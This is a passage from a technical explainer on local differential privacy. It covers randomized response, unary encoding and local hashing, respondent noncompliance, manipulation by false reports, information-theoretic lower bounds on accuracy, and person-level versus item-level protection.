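| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 | k = 165 |

*Standard error from the noise alone, in percentage points, for a rare value and 100,000 people.*

K-ary randomized response is the better choice when k is below 3e^ε + 2, because its variance is then lower than that of unary encoding. Otherwise, unary encoding is the better choice.

Even with the better method, a collector who estimates many values at once can mistake unused values for common ones. At ε = 1 with 100,000 people, the standard error is 0.61 percentage points. If the list has 1,024 values, most of which nobody holds, about 23 of the unused ones will have estimates above 1.2% by chance. The collector therefore has to set the threshold for calling a value common well above two standard errors.

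Unary encoding also makes each person send k bits, which is impractical if the values are, for example, all possible web addresses. Wang and colleagues shorten the message by *local hashing*. Each person picks a random function that sorts all k values into a few groups, reports which function they picked, and sends their own value's group by randomized response. The collector counts the report as support for every value in that group. The best number of groups is about e^ε + 1, or roughly four at ε = 1, which gives the same variance as optimized unary encoding. RAPPOR shortened its messages by a different method, which let two values partly overlap in the same message. At ε ≈ 4, local hashing has half RAPPOR's variance. Wang and colleagues left open whether any method could do better. More recently, Canonne and Gentle tightened the theoretical error bounds for such estimates and compared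 the existing algorithms at all levels of privacy.

Chrome collected some RAPPOR reports every 30 minutes, and randomizing the true answer afresh each time would soon have revealed it. RAPPOR instead randomizes each value once, stores the result, and randomizes that stored version again for each report. Someone who averages thousands of reports therefore recovers only the stored version. In the basic scheme, this limits the total ε to ln 9 (2.2) or ln 49 (3.9), depending on the setting. The full scheme, as implemented, had ε = 4.4 or 7.8. The limit covers only one value, so if a user changes their home page, the browser has to randomize the new one separately, which reveals more about them.

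### Whether people follow the instructions

The correction works only if reports follow the announced odds. Software can be programmed to follow them, but people using coins or spinners may misunderstand, distrust or ignore the instructions.

The same correction works for other survey designs meant to be easier or less threatening for respondents. If people with the trait say "yes" with probability a and people without it with probability b, the estimate is (s − b)/(a − b). In an *unrelated-question* design, chance determines whether someone answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether they were born in North Carolina. In a *forced-response* design, chance determines whether they answer truthfully or give a prescribed answer. In the *crosswise model*, they see a sensitive and a harmless question together and say only whether their two answers are the same or different.

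Not all of these designs meet the local inequality. One common version tells people to answer truthfully on heads and say "yes" on tails. A drug user who follows the instructions never says "no", so a "no" proves that the person is not a user, which no finite ε allows. The crosswise model meets the inequality only while the answer to the harmless question stays secret. If that question is whether someone's mother was born in January or February, ε is about 1.6, but a collector who knows the mother's birthday can work out the sensitive answer.

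*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined the evidence up to 2000. In six studies the researchers knew from other sources that every respondent had the sensitive trait, so every denial was false. On average, 38% of respondents falsely denied the trait under randomized response, against 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by telephone, 47% on paper questionnaires and 62% on computers. These results support Warner only weakly, because the averages have standard errors of 10 to 19 points and randomized response did worse than face-to-face interviews in two of the five studies that compared it with another method.

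Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also examined 32 studies that had no such records. Researchers in these studies usually treat a higher estimate as more accurate because they assume people under-report embarrassing things. By this standard, randomized response did better on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive topics.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested this standard with a dice game in which they could check for cheating. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play for a $2 prize. In one version, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats, but an honest group wins about one time in six, so the excess of claimed wins gave the cheating rate, about 25%. In the other version, players had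 to roll a six, and the website's record of each roll showed that about 5% cheated, and who they were. The researchers then asked players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by one of three randomized methods.

None of the randomized methods was more accurate overall than direct questioning. In the prediction game, only 10% of cheats admitted it when asked directly. The unrelated-question and forced-response designs did no better, beyond what chance could explain. The crosswise model got nearly 30% of cheats to admit it, and its estimate of the cheating rate was the closest to the truth, at a little over 15%. But it also produced false admissions from 10.7% of the honest players. Because three-quarters of the players were honest, these false admissions made up about half of the 15%.

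The problem was clearer in the game with recorded rolls. Direct questioning got the cheating rate about right, whereas the crosswise model overestimated it by 8 percentage points. The forced-response estimate was slightly negative, which suggests that some people refused to give the incriminating answer when the instructions required it. Höglinger and Jann also suggest that randomized response can encourage lying. Cheats who were asked directly could see that a lie might be checked, and about 70% confessed, whereas the randomized methods let them deny cheating safely. The players were paid online workers and the offense was small, so these results don't establish how drug users would answer a health department.

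The innocent "admissions" could come from people who answer at random. If a fraction γ of respondents do so, the crosswise estimate moves from π to (1 − γ)π + γ/2, which is closer to 50%. For a rare trait, this raises the estimate, just as greater honesty would. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, analyzed 141 items and found that crosswise estimates were on average 4.9 points higher than direct ones. If the trait is rare, one respondent in ten answering at random could produce a gap of that size even if nobody were more honest. When asked directly, between 2% and 19% of people have admitted to answering crosswise questions randomly.

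Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, propose measuring the share of people who answer at random, γ, by adding a harmless control statement whose correct answer is already known. Someone who answers at random gets it wrong half the time, so doubling the error rate gives γ. They reanalyzed four surveys of doping among elite athletes, correcting both for random answers and for people who habitually chose the answer that looked safer. The estimates fell by 18% to 41% of their original values. In one survey, the estimate fell from 16.6% to 9.8%, with an interval from 0 to 22%.

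These corrections are uncertain. The control statement was about whether athletes held a license or accreditation, and some didn't know because their sports associations had arranged it. The method also assumes that anyone who answers the control question at random also answers the doping question at random. If people take the doping question more seriously, the correction is too large.

Other researchers defend the crosswise model. Random answers raise the estimate for a rare trait but lower it for one that most people have, so an experiment that varies how common the trait is can distinguish random answers from honest ones. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, set out to do this and present their findings as evidence that the model is valid. Sayed and colleagues report that an experiment by the same group found no substantial effect of random answering.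 Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive road traffic behavior and told some to make themselves look good. This instruction distorted the estimates from direct questions but left the crosswise ones unchanged. That is an advantage over direct questions, but it doesn't rule out the false admissions that Höglinger and Jann reported, since confused people can give wrong answers without trying to look good.

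A collector can also estimate how many people give the safe answer whatever they are told to do. Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, do this by splitting the sample in two and giving each half different odds. In their simulated example, a spinner tells each of 1,000 people either to answer truthfully or to say "yes". The probability of a forced "yes" is 0.75 in one half and 0.25 in the other, and the shares who say "yes" are 69.2% and 25.4%. The ordinary correction for the first half alone gives an impossible estimate of −23% with the trait. If some people say "no" whatever the spinner shows, the expected "yes" share in each half is the share of people who are honest and have the trait, plus the forced probability times the share who are honest and don't have it. Solving the two equations gives 3.5% honest with the trait, 87.6% honest without it and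 8.9% who disobeyed. The true values in the simulation were 3.7%, 86.4% and 9.9%.

With 1,000 people and these odds, the method detects disobedience by a tenth of respondents more than 90% of the time. It doesn't show whether those who disobeyed have the trait, so in the example the true share could be anywhere from 3.5% to 12.4%, even before sampling error. Splitting the sample also works with the health department's version of randomized response, and both halves can stay within the agreed ε because the half with the lower p sends noisier reports.

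### People who send false reports on purpose

Some participants may want to change the result, for example to make a product look popular or drug use look common. In an ordinary survey, a non-user who claims to be a user adds one person to the count. Running the randomizer honestly on a false "yes" has the same effect on average, but a participant can do more damage by ignoring the coins and always reporting "yes".

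The correction counts each "yes" report as p/(2p − 1) people, or e^ε/(e^ε − 1), and each "no" as a negative number. If everyone follows the procedure honestly, these values average out to the correct total. Stronger privacy gives a dishonest participant more influence. Someone who always says "yes" counts as 1.5 people at ε = ln 3 and as 10.5 at ε = 0.1. If 100 of 10,000 participants do this, and none of them used the drug, the estimate rises by 1.5 or 10.5 percentage points, respectively.

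Extra participants reduce the noise but not the effect of a fixed percentage of false reports. If 1% of a million people always say "yes" at ε = ln 3, the estimate is 1.5 points too high, although the standard error is only 0.09 points. At small ε, about √n false reporters can move the estimate by one standard error, since each shifts the estimated total by roughly 1/ε people and the standard error of that total is roughly √n/ε people. In a survey of a million, that is 1,000 false reporters, or 0.1% of participants.

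When there are many possible values, the damage a false report can do depends heavily on the method. Under k-ary randomized response, a false report of a chosen value counts as (e^ε + k − 2)/(e^ε − 1) people. At ε = 1 and k = 1,024 this is 596 people, so 17 participants in a survey of 100,000 could add 10 points to the share of a value that nobody holds. Under optimized unary encoding, a false report adds only 3.2 people to a value, but it can support many values at once. Each report is a row of 1,024 bits, one per value, and at ε = 1 an honest participant's row contains about 276 ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. The collector can throw out a row that is all ones, but a row with ones in 276 chosen positions looks normal and adds 3.2 people to each of those values.

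Deniability protects attackers as well as honest people, so the collector can't identify an individual false report and can detect an attack only from patterns across many reports. Splitting the sample into halves with different randomization odds would expose people who say "yes" regardless of the odds, because the two halves would produce different estimates. But attackers who know the odds in their own half can say "yes" just often enough to make the estimates agree and still keep some of their extra influence.

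The collector can also limit how many reports one person sends, for example by requiring an account. This caps the number of false reports, but the collector then has to know who is reporting. A larger ε would reduce each attacker's influence toward that of one honest person, but it would weaken everyone's privacy. When k is large, unary encoding and local hashing have lower noise and also limit how far a single report can shift the estimate for any one value.

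## How many people are needed, and why no better design avoids the cost

Suppose the health department surveys a million people at ε = 0.1. With randomized response, the coins alone add a standard error of 1 percentage point to the estimated share of drug users. A trusted collector who added Laplace noise to the true count would add an error of 0.0014 points. Both surveys also have a sampling error of up to 0.05 points. The department would need about 400 million people to bring the total error of the local survey down to 0.05 points.

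The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of honest direct answers that would give the same accuracy. For randomized response in an evenly divided population, it is

n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²,

which is about nε²/4 when ε is small. A million reports at ε = 0.1 are therefore worth about 2,500 honest answers. They are worth fewer if the trait is rare, because direct answers would then be more accurate and the noise from the coins would be the same.

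| ε | People needed, randomized response | People needed, trusted collector | Reports worth one honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 3,140 | 401 |
| 0.5 | 41,700 | 2,530 | 17 |
| ln 3 | 10,000 | 2,510 | 4 |
| 2 | 4,310 | 2,500 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2,690 | 2,500 | 1.1 |

*For a standard error of 1 percentage point in an evenly divided population. Honest direct answers would take 2,500 people.*

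### Where the gap comes from

At ε = 0.1, a trusted collector adds noise once, with a standard deviation of 14 people. In the local model, each of a million people adds noise separately. These noises partly cancel, but the standard deviation of their sum still grows as √n, so the corrected total is typically off by about 10,000 people.

The odds bound implies that no randomizer can avoid an error of order √n. Suppose that each person's true answer is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After seeing the reports, the collector can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure of any one answer, so at ε = 0.1 each answer still has a variance of nearly 1/4. Because the answers are independent, these variances add up, and the number of true "yes" answers among the million people remains uncertain by about 500. A trusted collector would need to add noise of only about 14.

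That argument understates the loss, because the 500 hardly grows as ε shrinks. In *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011), first presented in 2008, Beimel, Nissim and Omri proved lower bounds on the error in adding up n private bits. Chan, Shi and Song strengthened the result in 2012. *On Computing Pairwise Statistics with Local Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) states it as a squared error of at least order 1/(ε²n) in the estimated average, however many rounds of messages people exchange with the collector. The noise variance of randomized response is about 1/(ε²n) at small ε, so a better design could improve only the constant factor.

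### Two cities that are hard to tell apart

Duchi and colleagues found a more general argument that also covers medians, predictive models and other quantities. It starts from the statistician Lucien Le Cam's method of turning estimation into a choice between two possibilities. Suppose 50% of adults used the drug in one city and 51% in another. Anyone who could always estimate the share to within less than half a point could tell which city a set of reports came from. So if the two cities' reports are too similar to tell apart, nobody can estimate the share that accurately.

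The proof uses two measures of how different two distributions P and Q are. One is the *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For two cities with different shares of users, it is the difference between the shares, here 0.01. The best test for telling P from Q has an average error of (1 − TV)/2.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

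D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the data really come from P. It measures how much evidence for P over Q one observation provides on average. Its advantage is that it adds up over independent observations, which total variation does not. Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ D/2, converts the sum back into a limit on testing.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of the true data in the two cities, and M₁ and M₂ the distributions of the reports after everyone has used the same ε-private randomizer R. The *information-contraction inequality* is

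D(M₁‖M₂) + D(M₂‖M₁) ≤ (e^ε − 1)² · TV(P₁, P₂)².

The proof has three steps.

1. For any report w, M₁(w) − M₂(w) is the sum of Pr[R(u) = w] · (P₁(u) − P₂(u)) over all data values u. The positive differences between P₁ and P₂ add up to TV(P₁, P₂) and the negative ones to minus the same amount. So M₁(w) and M₂(w) differ by at most TV(P₁, P₂) times the gap between the largest and smallest values of Pr[R(u) = w]. Let r(w) be the smallest. Privacy limits the largest to e^ε · r(w), so the gap is at most (e^ε − 1) · r(w).
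2. M₁(w) and M₂(w) are both averages of Pr[R(u) = w], so neither is below r(w). The logarithm of a/b is never larger in size than |a − b|/min(a, b). So the logarithm of M₁(w)/M₂(w) is at most (e^ε − 1) · TV(P₁, P₂) in size.
3. The two KL divergences together equal the sum over w of (M₁(w) − M₂(w)) · log(M₁(w)/M₂(w)). By the first two steps, each term is at most (e^ε − 1)² · TV(P₁, P₂)² · r(w). The values r(w) add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of all the reports from any one u add up to 1.

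Duchi and colleagues state the inequality with an extra factor of min{4, e^(2ε)} because they estimate the gap in step 1 more loosely.

The inequality holds even when a single raw record can prove which population it came from. Suppose that nobody in one city uses a certain drug and 1% of people in another do. A raw record of a user must come from the second city, so one of the KL divergences between the raw data distributions is infinite. If people instead send reports at ε = 0.1, the average evidence per person is at most about 0.000001.

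### From one report to n people

If people's reports are independent, the total KL divergence over n people is n times that of one report. The smaller of the two divergences is at most half their sum, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the complete sets of reports from the two cities is at most

½ · √n · (e^ε − 1) · Δ,

where Δ is the difference between the cities' true shares. A tester who wants an average error of 25% or less needs this distance to be at least 1/2, which takes at least 1/((e^ε − 1)²Δ²) people. At ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, that is about 900,000. Randomized response does it with about 1.8 million, so no other method could cut the number by much more than half. With honest direct answers, 4,600 people would be enough.

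The same calculation limits the accuracy of any estimate. Choose the two cities so that Δ = 1/((e^ε − 1)√n). Any test then has an average error of at least 25%, and whenever an estimate falls nearer to the wrong city's share, it is off by at least Δ/2. In at least one of the two cities, the mean squared error is therefore at least

1/(16n(e^ε − 1)²).

With a million people at ε = 0.1, this is a typical error of at least 0.24 percentage points. Randomized response has 1 point.

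If the shares are close to 50%, one honest answer contributes about 4Δ² to the sum of the two KL divergences. One private report contributes at most (e^ε − 1)²Δ², or about ε²Δ² when ε is small. So for small ε, n private reports have an effective sample size of at most about nε²/4, meaning they distinguish the cities no better than that many honest answers would.

Duchi and colleagues also cover the case where the collector chooses each person's question after seeing earlier reports. Each new report must still satisfy the inequality given all earlier reports, so the contributions still add up and only the constant changes.

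### Sharper constants

The original paper gave the effective sample size as at most 4ε²n, for ε up to about 0.66. This is 16 times as many as randomized response achieves, so in principle a much better method could have existed. Later work has closed the gap. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) sets the 2013 inequality beside two stronger results. Kairouz and colleagues showed that an ε-private randomizer shrinks the total variation distance between any two populations to at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) of its original size. Asoodeh and Zhang showed that the KL divergence shrinks to at most the square of this factor:

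D(M₁‖M₂) ≤ ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² · D(P₁‖P₂).

The new inequality shows that n reports contain no more evidence, measured by KL divergence, than n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² raw observations. This bound equals the effective sample size of randomized response in an evenly divided population. At ε = ln 3 the factor is 1/4, which is why Warner needed 400 people where a truthful survey needed 100. The inequality also remains useful at large ε, where the (e^ε − 1)² in the 2013 version would allow a report to contain more evidence than the raw answer.

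A particular randomizer can lose much more than the inequality requires. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the exact worst-case factor for a randomizer if both ε and its effect on total variation are known. For randomized response with k possible answers, the factor is

(e^ε − 1)²/((e^ε + k − 1)(e^ε + 1)).

At ε = 1, a randomized response report retains at most 21% of the KL divergence between two distributions of true answers when there are two possible answers, and less than 0.1% when there are 1,024. This is why unary encoding works better for long lists of possible answers.

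### Many facts about each person

Estimates get less accurate as the collector asks more questions. Suppose the department asks d yes/no questions instead of one, while keeping each person's total ε the same. If everyone answers every question with ε/d each, the variance of each estimate rises by a factor of about d². A better design divides people into d groups and has each group answer one question with the whole ε. Each question then has only n/d respondents, so its variance rises by a factor of d. With a million people, 100 questions and ε = 1, the standard error from the noise is about 10 percentage points per question if everyone answers every question, and about 1 point if each person answers only one.

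With groups, the total squared error over all d questions is of order d²/(nε²) for ε up to 1. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, proved that no locally private method can improve on this order, even if people and the collector exchange messages for any number of rounds. Honest answers to all the questions would have a total squared error of order d/n, so the effective sample size is about nε²/d.

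The error formula changes if the limit applies to each person's data as a whole. Suppose each person holds a list of d numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, so the data lie in a ball (the *ℓ₂ ball*) instead of a cube. The average of n such lists has a squared error of at most 1/n without privacy and of order d/(nε²) with it. The private error for the cube has d² in place of d only because a point in the cube can be √d times as long. The effective sample size is again nε²/d.

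Duchi and colleagues reach this rate on the ball with a version of randomized response for directions. The person's device splits a large sphere into two halves, one facing the person's data and one facing away. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) it reports a random point from the half that faces the data, and otherwise a random point from the other half. If the list is shorter than the maximum length, the device first sometimes reverses its direction, so that the reports are correct on average. The sphere's radius has to be of order √d/ε, so the error grows with d.

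Design matters much more here than for a single question. Adding independent Laplace noise to each of the d numbers also satisfies the guarantee, but its squared error on the ball is of order d²/(nε²). In an experiment based on 959,715 hospital visits, Duchi and colleagues used ε = 1/2 to estimate how often patients had used each of 27 drugs. Their best method, a similar one for the cube, had about a fifth of the average error of Laplace noise.

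Higher dimension can also cancel the benefit of collecting more data about each person. The same paper used 190,000 Chinese blog posts to predict from a post's words whether the authorities had censored it, a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. Without privacy, using 458 words instead of 24 cut the error rate from 35% to 26%. With the best private method at ε = 1, the error rate was 43% for 24 words and 44% for 458. At ε = 4, it was 40% and 41%.

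Statisticians can often handle many measurements if only a few matter. If at most one of d averages differs from zero, finding and estimating it without privacy has a squared error of order log(d)/n, so d can be far larger than n. When everyone reports once and the questions are fixed in advance, local privacy raises the error to order d·log(d)/(nε²), and accurate estimation is impossible once d is as large as n. Duchi and colleagues suggested that a collector who could change the questions along the way might do better.

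### When a single statistic is expensive

The number of quantities a collector wants to estimate does not always predict how many people are needed. Entropy, for example, is a single number that measures how evenly people are spread over S categories. According to *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), the number of people needed for an informative estimate of entropy rises from order S without privacy to order S²/ε² with it. For 1,000 categories at ε = 0.5, that is an increase from thousands to millions. Entropy depends heavily on categories with few people, which are the hardest to estimate accurately through the noise.

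Learning a complete distribution over D categories means estimating every category's share. Doing this with total variation error α takes about D/α² people without privacy and D²/(ε²α²) with local differential privacy. *Efficient Agnostic Learning of Univariate Densities Under Local Differential Privacy* (Afzali, Ashtiani and Sabato, 2026) shows that fewer people can be enough when the data have a simple shape. For a mixture of m bell curves, the number needed is about m²/(ε²α²), apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for methods that ask each person one question fixed in advance.

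Estimation is also easier when the values have an order, as ages do. A collector may want the whole curve showing the share of people below each age. For smooth distributions whose density is positive throughout a bounded range, Liu, Chang and Hu (2026), in *Sharp Critical Rates for Locally Private Distribution Estimation*, find that the squared error of the curve, averaged over the range, is of order (log N)²/N, where N = nε². This is only a logarithmic factor larger than the squared error of a single average.

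Some statistics depend on pairs of people, such as the average difference in income between two people chosen at random. A trusted collector can compute these and add noise to the result, but each local randomizer sees only one person's data. Ghazi and colleagues still achieve a squared error of order log(n)/(ε²n) from a single report per person when the statistic changes smoothly with the data. The best earlier method had an error of order 1/(ε√n).

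### Data with no upper limit

All of these results assume that the data have a known range. Incomes, debts and investment returns have none, and a local randomizer must hide the largest conceivable value as well as a typical one. The usual remedy is to cut values off at some limit T. The noise then has to be of order T/ε per person, so it contributes T²/(nε²) to the squared error of the average. If the data have a variance of at most 1, the cut-off biases the average by up to about 1/T, which contributes 1/T². A higher limit reduces the bias and increases the noise. The two are equal when T is (nε²)^(1/4), and the squared error is then of order

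1/√(nε²).

When only the variance of the data is known to be bounded, the best achievable mean squared error for estimating a mean is of the order of 1/√(nε²) under local privacy, compared with 1/n without privacy. To halve the typical error, a collector with raw data needs four times as many people, and a collector in the local model needs sixteen times as many. At ε = 0.1, a million people give an estimate about as accurate as raw data from of the order of 100 people.

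No other method can improve on this order, as the two-city argument shows. In one city, just under 1% of people have gained 10 units on their investments, and in the other the same share have lost 10 units. Everybody else has broken even, so the variance is about 1 in both cities and the averages are about +0.1 and −0.1. With raw data, the collector could identify the city from the first person who has not broken even. But the inequality for private reports depends on the cities only through their total variation distance, which is about 0.01. Even with a million reports at ε = 0.1, any test is wrong at least a quarter of the time, so the collector can't reliably tell whether the average person gained or lost.

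A collector can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by estimating the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. If the median lies within a known range, the typical error is of order 1/√(nε²) as a fraction of that range, the normal rate for local privacy. Duchi and colleagues reach this rate by using randomized response to ask people in turn whether their value is above or below the current guess, and moving the guess a little after each reply. They compared this method on 252,540 salaries with a simpler one that added Laplace noise to each salary. Their method's error was usually smaller by several orders of magnitude, and was about a sixth as large in the case most favorable to the simpler method.

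| What the collector estimates | Squared error without privacy | Squared error under local privacy, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One average, bounded data | 1/n | 1/(nε²) |
| One average, finite variance only | 1/n | 1/√(nε²) |
| d yes/no averages, errors added up | d/n | d²/(nε²) |
| Average of a list in the ℓ₂ ball | 1/n | d/(nε²) |
| Smooth density curve | n^(−2/3) | (nε²)^(−1/2) |

*Orders of magnitude only, without constants. For the density curve, the slope is limited but higher derivatives are not.*

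### What a larger ε buys

For a single yes/no question, the cost soon disappears as ε grows. At ε = 4, randomized response needs only 8% more people than honest answers would. With many independent facts per person, the gain is much slower. Duchi and Rogers show that the effective sample size is of order

n · min{ε, ε², d}/d.

The effective sample size grows as ε² up to ε = 1, and in proportion to ε after that. With a million people and 1,000 facts about each, it is of order 1,000 at ε = 1 and 8,000 at ε = 8. Reaching the full million would take an ε of about 1,000, which is too large to protect anyone.

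Their proof treats a private report as a short message. They show that an ε-private report reveals at most about min{ε, ε²} units of information about a person's data, then apply known limits on what a central server can learn from many machines that each send only a few bits. Describing d independent yes/no facts takes d bits, so when d is much larger than 8, a report that can convey only 8 bits leaves out most of the facts, however the device encodes them.

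This limit applies to facts that vary independently. If each person holds just one value from a long list, such as their home page, that value determines all the other entries. The noise variance of unary encoding then falls roughly as e^(−ε), so moving from ε = 2 to ε = 4 cuts it by a factor of nearly 10. This gives collectors a strong incentive to choose a larger ε for such surveys. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, think the severe loss of accuracy at small ε is probably why many deployed systems use large values, and note that the resulting protection is weak and hard to interpret.

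### Allowing a small probability of failure

Many applications of the central model use a slightly weaker rule, which permits outcomes that break the e^ε limit as long as they are very unlikely. The local version, *approximate local privacy*, requires

Pr[R(u) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(u′) ∈ S] + δ

for all data values u and u′ and every set S of reports. With δ = 0 it is the ordinary rule. A trusted collector can often gain accuracy by accepting a tiny δ, but a collector in the local model can't. Grosse and colleagues cite proofs that it is always possible to reduce an approximately private local randomizer to an ordinary one, so that δ brings no benefit in accuracy.

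The contraction factor gives a sense of why. For approximate local privacy, Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, put the largest share of the total variation distance that can survive at

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, the new limit is only 0.002% larger than with δ = 0. A yes/no randomizer reaches it by reporting the false answer with probability (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) instead of 1/(e^ε + 1), a difference too small for the collector to notice.

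A larger δ can improve accuracy, but with an unacceptable loss of privacy. Suppose each person sends their true answer with probability δ and a blank otherwise. This satisfies the rule with ε = 0. At δ = 0.0025, a survey of a million people yields about 2,500 true answers, which gives about the same accuracy as randomized response at ε = 0.1, but the collector knows each of those answers for certain. To rule this out, δ has to be well below 1/n, and then it makes almost no difference to accuracy.

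Other ways of relaxing the rule do not help much either. *Rényi differential privacy* limits a kind of average of the likelihood ratio instead of its largest value. *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018), by Duchi and Ruan, proves an inequality for one such average that is similar to the original inequality, with a constant of 4ε² per person. Duchi and Rogers found that when estimating d-dimensional averages, even the weakest rule in this family reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

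### Assuming something about the population

Grosse and colleagues obtain a real saving by changing what the guarantee covers. Their measure, *pointwise maximal leakage*, limits how much a report can improve an adversary's chances of guessing something about a person. Local differential privacy is equivalent to imposing this limit for every possible population, including those in which some values are extremely rare. They impose it only for populations in which every value has a probability of at least c. The number of people needed to tell two such populations apart is then of order 1/(η² · TV²), where for a yes/no question

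η = min{1, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε(1 − 2c) + 1)}.

A larger c brings η closer to 1, and at η = 1 privacy costs nothing.

If c = 1/4, η reaches 1 at ε = ln 4, where people can send their true answers. Every answer had a probability of at least 25% beforehand, so revealing it multiplies its probability by at most 4, which the limit allows. Randomized response at the same ε has people lie one time in five, which reduces the effective sample size to 36% of n. For facts that are common and not very sensitive, it may be reasonable to accept the weaker guarantee to avoid losing the other 64%. But in the health department's survey, the weaker guarantee would let the department record exactly who had used the drug.

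## Why a person's whole dataset counts as one record

In the surveys so far, each person held a single answer or a short, fixed list of answers. A phone holds thousands of messages, searches and clicks, so a collector who wants to learn from them has to decide what ε covers. By default, ε covers the randomizer's whole input, which counts as one record. If the input is the thousand messages a woman wrote this year, replacing them with a thousand completely different ones, or with an empty folder, can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This limit is the same however many messages she wrote. The guarantee is called *person-level* protection.

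*Item-level* protection is weaker. It requires the inequality only for two collections that differ in one item, and a phone can meet it by running a separate randomizer on every message. Changing k messages can then change the odds by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.1 per message, an observer learns almost nothing about any one message. But if 300 of the thousand messages concern an illness, the reports could change the odds that the person has it by a factor of up to e^30, which is too large a bound to offer meaningful protection.

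A company can describe either design as local differential privacy with the same ε, because a phone can treat a single message as a database with one entry. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues rule this out by requiring each person's total privacy loss to stay within ε. Other authors often don't, so a reader has to check whether the input is one message or a person's whole dataset.

### Three ways to use a thousand messages

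Person-level protection seems to waste most of the data. Suppose a collector wants to know what share of all messages contain an emoji. There are n people with T messages each, and the total privacy loss from everything a person reports must stay within ε. Assume for now that all messages are independent random draws from the same population, so one person's share differs from another's only by chance.

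If each of n people holds T messages, each person can report on every message by randomized response, using ε/T for each. The noise variance of one report is then about T²/ε². Averaging over all nT reports reduces it to about T/(nε²), so the estimate gets worse as people hold more messages. Alternatively, each person can pick one message at random and use all of ε to report on it. The variance is then about 1/(nε²), but the other messages contribute nothing to the estimate.

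It is better for people to summarize their messages first and then randomize the summary, but adding Laplace noise directly to each person's share doesn't help. The noise still has to hide the difference between a share of 0% and one of 100%, so its scale is 1/ε however many messages went into the share. A better approach is to find roughly where the answer lies, then add only enough noise to hide differences within that region. *Rate Optimality and Phase Transition for User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (Kent, Berrett and Yu, 2026) analyzes a method of this kind. With 10,000 people, 1,000 messages each and ε = 1, it could work as follows.

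1. The collector divides the scale from 0% to 100% into 20 intervals of 5 points each.
2. Half of the people work out their own share and mark the interval it falls in. They send the row of 20 bits by unary encoding, the method in which a person randomizes every bit separately.
3. The collector picks the interval with the most votes and adds the neighboring interval on each side, which gives a range of 15 points.
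4. The other 5,000 people work out their own share. If it lies outside the range, they move it to the nearest end. They then add Laplace noise of scale 0.15/ε and send the result.
5. The collector averages these 5,000 reports.

Each person sends only one report, so that report can use the whole of ε. The vote is reliable because a person's own share is typically within 1.6 percentage points of the true share, so nearly all the marks land in one or two intervals. At ε = 1, an interval that everybody marks collects about 3,110 votes, and an interval that nobody marks collects about 1,890, each give or take 35. If the true share lies on the border between two intervals, the votes split between them, but either winner is acceptable because the collector widens the winning interval.

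People with more messages have more accurate shares, so the intervals can be narrower. Their width can shrink as 1/√T, so the noise variance shrinks as 1/T and the squared error is about 1/(nTε²), apart from logarithmic factors. The logarithmic factors arise because Kent and colleagues widen the intervals by a factor that grows slowly with the data, so that hardly anyone's share falls outside the range.

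| Method | Squared error | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split ε over all messages | T/(nε²) | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Report on one message | 1/(nε²) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Locate, then randomize | 1/(nTε²), up to logarithms | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.095 |

*The last three columns give the standard error from the noise alone, in percentage points, for 10,000 people and ε = 1. The interval width in the last row is 5 points at T = 1,000 and shrinks as 1/√T.*

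With 100 messages per person, locating the range first is no more accurate than having everyone report on one message, because half the people use their report to vote on the range and it is still wide. With 1,000 messages each, 10,000 people do about as well as 130,000 people who each report on one message, which is a large gain but far short of the ten million messages that the 10,000 people hold. From there, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/(nTε²) for n people with T messages each, so quadrupling either n or T halves the noise.

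Kent and colleagues also tried the method on real records from 822 Texas police officers, with 300 traffic stops each, to estimate the share of stops that led to a search. When ε was at least 1, locating first gave a smaller error than having each officer report on one stop or add noise to their overall average. When they estimated the shares of four racial groups among the people stopped, locating first gave a smaller error only when ε was at least 2. With 822 officers, a small ε leaves too few reliable votes.

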